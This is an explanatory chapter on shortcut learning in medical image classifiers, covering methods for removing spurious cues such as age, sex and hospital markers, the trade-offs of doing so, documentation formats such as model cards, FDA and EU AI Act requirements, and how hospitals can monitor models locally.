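In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tested a simple repair on a network meant to detect heart failure. They had X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure from one hospital, and at least two clinicians had reviewed each patient's chart and images. They chose the training patients so that everyone with heart failure was at least 63 and everyone without it was younger. A network could therefore classify every training patient correctly by estimating age. In the test set of 111 patients, age and heart failure were unrelated.

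The repair relies on a second disease that has no link to the cue:

1. Train a DenseNet-121 on everyday photographs, then on the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert collections.
2. Train it further to recognise pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, chosen so that pneumonia is not linked to age.
3. Freeze every layer except the last.
4. Train the last layer, which combines 1,024 features into a score, to predict heart failure from the skewed data.

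The idea came from clinicians, who look for fluid in the lungs when they suspect either pneumonia or heart failure, so features that help with pneumonia should also help with heart failure. The frozen layers aren't trained on the skewed data, so they can't learn new ways of estimating age from it. The last layer can only reweight the features those layers already produce.

The researchers repeated the experiment with four other cues, linking each one perfectly to heart failure in training. These are the AUCs for heart failure on the test patients:

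| Cue linked to heart failure | Ordinary training | Frozen after the public collections | Frozen after the pneumonia step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The gain from 0.66 to 0.84 for age is large, but the small test set leaves wide confidence intervals (0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92). Freezing a network trained on the public collections produced two-thirds of that gain without the pneumonia step, which is useful to developers who have no carefully chosen second dataset. Results generally got worse when Jabbour and colleagues let the skewed data change more of the layers.

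The repair was only partial. The repaired network's heart failure score still separated women from men (AUC 0.84, down from 0.92) better than it separated patients with heart failure from those without it (AUC 0.73).

In an experiment with planted shortcuts, the method recovered less of the lost performance when the shortcut was easier to learn, although easier shortcuts did more damage. The researchers smoothed the X-rays of patients with heart failure slightly more or less than the others, and made the difference easy, moderately hard or hard for a network to detect. Without a link between smoothing and heart failure, a network reached an AUC of 0.82. The method raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.82 with the hard shortcut, but only from 0.53 to 0.69 with the easy one.

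The developer doesn't need labels for the cue in the heart failure data, but does need a second disease that is not strongly linked to the cue, which is hard to check without knowing what the cue is. In the experiment with planted cues, a weak link did little harm, but when the link was strong, the method did little better than ordinary training, at least for the easier cues. The two diseases must also share visible signs, so features learned from pneumonia would probably be a poor basis for detecting a hip fracture.

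### Separating the disease from the cue inside the network

Other repairs use labels for the cue. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a benchmark published in February 2026, compares several of them on three tasks. The first is sorting handwritten digits, where the cue is stroke thickness. The second is detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, where the cue is the patient's sex. The third is detecting drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, where the cue is a deliberately added filter. The cue matched the class label in 95% of the training images.

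The simplest method, rebalancing, shows the network the rare combinations more often, until the cue no longer predicts the label. Disentanglement methods change the network instead. The benchmark's networks turn an image into four numbers, of which two (z₁) have to predict the disease and two (z₂) the cue. Training minimises

loss = ½ (error on the disease + error on the cue) + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other, and λ sets how much that matters. If D is zero, the disease numbers contain no information about the cue numbers. The researchers tried three measures of dependence. One is distance correlation, which compares how far apart images lie in each pair, and another is mutual information, which a separate network has to estimate. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to read the cue from the features while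 the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

The chest X-ray results below are averages over five trained networks. Sex and disease were unrelated in the balanced test set. In the reversed test set, the link between them was the opposite of the one in training for 95% of the images.

| Method | AUC, balanced | AUC, reversed | Accuracy of reading sex from the disease numbers | Training time, minutes |
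|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

The researchers recommend distance correlation with rebalancing, which did best most consistently across the three tasks and trained quickly. On the eye scans with the link reversed, it reached an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone and 0.74 for ordinary training. On the chest X-rays, it beat rebalancing alone by only 0.01, while the results of rebalancing alone varied by about 0.05 from one network to the next. A developer with a similar problem in X-rays would get nearly all the benefit from rebalancing alone.

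After rebalancing, sex could still be predicted from the disease numbers with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing. Even so, the AUC on the reversed data rose from 0.46 to 0.84. A network can keep some information about a cue and mostly stop using it, as the comparisons of encoding and use had suggested.

Every repair in this benchmark needed training images labelled for the cue, so none of them can be used against a cue that nobody has named. The researchers warn that a model can switch to another shortcut when one stops working, but they tested one known cue at a time and didn't measure this. The repairs also helped less when fewer of the images with the cue had the same label. For the digits, they made little difference until about 85% did.

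### Repair with eight counterexamples

Rebalancing works only if there are images that break the pattern, and a hospital's data may contain very few. Delzer and Bender, whose 2026 study also tested SpRAy, compared five repairs under this condition. In most of their tasks, they had 800 training images and 200 for choosing between versions of a model. In most cases, 98% of a class followed the link, which left eight training images for each rare combination of class and cue. The methods were:

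- **Last-layer retraining** trains the last layer again on a small set with equal numbers of every combination.
- **Group DRO** trains the whole network and gives the most weight to the combinations with the largest errors.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal activity that stands for the cue, much as TCAV does, and removes that component from every image.
- **RR-ClArC** uses the same direction, but adds a penalty during training if moving along it changes the score.
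- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation** edits each image until the model changes its answer, and a teacher then judges the result. If the teacher thinks the edited image still belongs to its old class, the edit has changed only something irrelevant. The image joins the training data with its old label.

The researchers tested all five on nine tasks. Three were medical. Two of those were versions of detecting breast cancer that has spread, using tissue images from two hospitals whose images differed in colouring. The third was judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, where size was the cue. The other six tasks used photographs of faces and drawings of squares. The score was the mean of the accuracies in the four combinations of class and cue. The table's averages over tasks are calculated from the published results.

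| Method | All nine tasks | Three medical tasks | Labels for the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 67.7% | none |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 75.9% | a balanced set |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 77.6% | every image |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 76.7% | a representative sample |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 78.7% | a representative sample |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 79.3% | none |

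Counterfactual knowledge distillation was best in six of the nine tasks, and it is the only method that doesn't need labels for the cue. But its lead comes from the faces and squares. On the medical images, all five methods were within four percentage points of one another. On one of the tissue tasks, counterfactual knowledge distillation left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered accuracy in the worst-served group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

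The teacher was also unusually good. The researchers used a second model that they had trained on balanced data, which a developer with a shortcut problem doesn't have. In practice the teacher would be a clinician. With four edited images for every original, she would have to judge about 4,000 edited images to repair a model built on 1,000. Marking whether each of the 1,000 originals contains a known cue would often be less work. But she can judge the edited images without knowing what the cue is, because she only has to say whether the disease is still there.

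The other four methods need labels, which SpRAy could supply in only five of the nine tasks, and the accuracy of those labels varied. RR-ClArC raised the follicle model's average accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy.

Choosing between versions of a repaired model was also unreliable, because the researchers usually had only two images of each rare combination to compare them on, and measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They also reused training images for last-layer retraining, although the method's inventors recommend fresh ones. The network had usually memorised the training images and had little left to learn from them. Last-layer retraining came second in the follicle task, which had 93 images per combination, so its low average is not a good reason for a developer who can set aside a few hundred new images to reject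 it.

These results and the February benchmark suggest that the number of images that contradict the shortcut matters at least as much as the choice of method. Plain rebalancing did nearly as well as any other method with a large collection, but none of the repairs was reliable with eight images per combination.

### What a repair can cost the hospital that keeps the model

A cue that is useless elsewhere can be informative where the data came from. In the example with the shadow and the marker, a model that used both had an internal AUC of 0.92, and one that used only the shadow had 0.75. If the model stays at the training hospital and staff keep placing markers as before, removing its dependence on the marker makes it miss more disease and raise more false alarms, with no benefit.

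If a model will be sold to other hospitals, whether to repair it depends on how many of them resemble the training hospital. Suppose that some buyers place markers exactly as the training hospital does and the rest mark half of all images at random, where the unrepaired model's AUC is 0.63. The repair then lowers AUC by 0.17 at each hospital of the first kind and raises it by 0.12 at each of the others. It raises the average AUC unless more than about 41% of the buyers place markers as the training hospital does. The average is a crude guide, because a hospital where the AUC is 0.63 doesn't benefit from better results elsewhere.

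This objection to repair applies to some cues more than others. The traces that distinguish NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones can't help rank patients within either hospital, so neither loses anything when a developer removes them. Cues that vary between patients at one hospital, such as the department or a chest drain, can help there, unless the doctor already takes them into account.

Some cues also predict the disease in most places. Jabbour and colleagues point out that older adults have a greater risk of pneumonia in general, so a model that learns this may do better at a new hospital too. Removing age would make the model worse at both the new hospital and the original one.

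Removing a cue can also damage the intended rule. Pahde and colleagues can use the direction that represents a cue to outline it in each image, so that a developer could mask rulers or plasters automatically. But they warn that a cue may cover the tissue that matters, and that a network may represent a cue and a real sign together. They give the example of a melanoma detector that mixes the colour patterns of a dangerous mole with natural variation in skin tone. Suppressing the detector's response to skin tone could weaken its response to those colour patterns.

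Developers could also keep the cue and let each hospital set its weight. In the formula for the log-odds, only the third term depends on local habits. A hospital could count how often the marker appears among its own diseased and healthy patients and replace the factor of 4.5 with its own ratio, which would be 1 where staff mark at random. This requires that someone has identified the cue and that the model keeps the terms separate, which an ordinary image network doesn't do.

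### Where a context assumption would go in the paperwork

If developers don't remove a dependence, they can record it. Two formats for this are well established. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that dataset creators answer a standard list of questions, as makers of electronic components publish their operating limits. The questions cover why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a short document for a trained model, covering its intended use, its training and test data, and its results for different groups and conditions.

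Neither format has a field with the name "context assumption", but several could hold one:

| Document | Field | What the pneumonia classifier's developers could have entered |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Composition | The share of images with pneumonia at each hospital |
| Datasheet | Collection process | Which patients each hospital imaged on portable scanners |
| Datasheet | Labelling | The different labelling procedures |
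| Datasheet | Uses | A warning that the hospital predicts the label |
| Model card | Factors | Hospital, scanner and department |
| Model card | Quantitative analyses | The AUC within each hospital as well as overall |
| Model card | Caveats and recommendations | The conditions under which the overall AUC holds |

The "factors" field of a model card is the most useful for recording shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list the groups of people, instruments and environments that might affect performance, to distinguish the factors they think relevant from those they tested, and to explain any difference. A developer who wrote "scanner: relevant, not tested" would give a hospital a good reason to test for scanner effects.

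Both documents record only what their authors think is worth recording. A developer can fill in every field of a model card truthfully and still report only the pooled AUC. If anyone checks the answers, it is a buyer or a regulator.

### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical AI products before they are sold. In draft guidance on AI-enabled device software from January 2025, it recommended that companies keep their test data independent of development and describe their training and test data, including where the data came from and how well they represent the intended patients. It also presented a model card as one way to inform users. Companies don't have to follow guidance if they can meet the legal requirements in another way.

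Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers of certified health records software to give users 31 items of information about the predictive tools they supply with it. These include the intended patients, uses to avoid, the relevance of the training data to the place of use, and the results of external tests. This is the US requirement best suited to recording a context assumption. But it covers tools that the developer supplies as part of the certified software, so an X-ray model that a hospital buys separately may fall outside it. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping the requirement.

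The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, which include most AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Under Article 10, developers must state their assumptions about what their data measure and represent, and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Under Article 13, they must include in the instructions for users the accuracy they measured and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it, for example that the AUC is lower at hospitals that place markers differently. Article 11 also requires them to prepare detailed technical documentation, but that is for the authorities, and a hospital normally sees only the instructions.

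These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until then, European hospitals depend on the existing device rules and on what they can negotiate in contracts.

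Public documents have often left out what a receiving hospital would need. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, read the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices and found that 93 did not report a test at more than one site. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A Trustworthy AI Reality-Check*, scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products approved for sale in Europe. The median product received 29% of the possible points, and information about training data and the limits of use was among the most common gaps. Both studies covered only public documents, and companies may have run tests they never published, but unpublished tests are of little help to a hospital deciding whether to reuse a model.

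### The statement that the pneumonia classifier lacked

The pooled pneumonia classifier of Zech and colleagues can serve as an example. In its shortest form, the missing statement would be: if the sites, markers and prevalence are as in training, the AUC is 0.931. A version that a hospital could use would be longer:

> The AUC is 0.931 on held-out X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai combined. This figure applies if your patients come from the two hospitals in the same proportions as ours, about 1% of the NIH patients and 34% of the Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia, and the two groups' images differ in markers, scanners and processing as ours did. Within a single hospital, the AUC was 0.733 (NIH) and 0.805 (Mount Sinai). At a third site it was 0.815, based on 39 cases. We suspect that the model recognises the hospital, but we don't know from which features.

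Writing the conditions down makes it obvious that no hospital can meet them. A buyer needs the figures for individual hospitals, which were available from the same internal test.

A receiving hospital could check some of the conditions itself:

| Condition | Can the hospital check it? |
|---|---|
| Patients come from both training hospitals | Yes, and the answer is no |
| Pneumonia is as common as in training | Yes, by counting confirmed cases, if it defines pneumonia in the same way |
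| "Pneumonia" means what it meant in the training labels | Partly, if the developer publishes the labelling rules |
| The same kinds of patients get portable X-rays | Yes, from its own records, if the developer publishes its figures |
| Markers look the same | Yes, by comparing X-rays with sample images |
| Scanners and image processing leave the same traces | Only in part: it can compare models and settings, but many traces are invisible |
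| The model uses no other cue | No |

Most of these checks take little effort and don't require the hospital to run the model, but they do require information from the developer. For example, a hospital can't compare its own prevalence with that of the training data unless the developer has published the training figure. The statement should call the condition on markers a suspicion, because nobody showed that the classifier relied on them.

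### Assumptions that nobody has found

A developer can write down only the dependences that someone has noticed. Before a radiologist reviewed the errors of the CheXNet reproduction, an accurate model card for it would have reported an AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs and would not have mentioned chest drains. An emergency department reading that card would have had no reason to hesitate before using the model.

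Developers can reduce this problem by publishing facts about the data as well as conclusions about the model. If they print a table of diseased and healthy cases for each hospital, scanner and department, readers can look for dependences that the developers missed. The formula for the hospital-only rule, (1 + a − b)/2, works for any cue that is either present or absent, and it needs only the cue's shares among diseased and healthy cases. A result near 0.5 means that the cue alone could have helped the model very little. The calculation doesn't require a model, but someone must have recorded the cue.

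Hospitals therefore still need to test a model locally even when its documentation is good, and one test before installation isn't enough. The staff who replace a scanner may not know that a model depends on it, so hospitals should decide in advance which changes call for a new test.

Between tests, a hospital can monitor how often the model raises an alarm without needing any diagnoses. If its staff used to place markers as the training hospitals did but began to mark every image, the imaginary model would multiply the odds of disease by 4.5 instead of 0.125 for patients who previously would not have had a marker. Its estimate of their odds would rise 36-fold, and it would raise many more alarms. The hospital would notice, although it would still have to rule out a real outbreak.

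Other changes don't affect the number of alarms. If staff kept marking the same share of images but began choosing them at random, a model that flagged every marked image would raise as many alarms as before, but for the wrong patients. To notice this, the hospital has to compare a sample of the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses, including those of patients the model did not flag.
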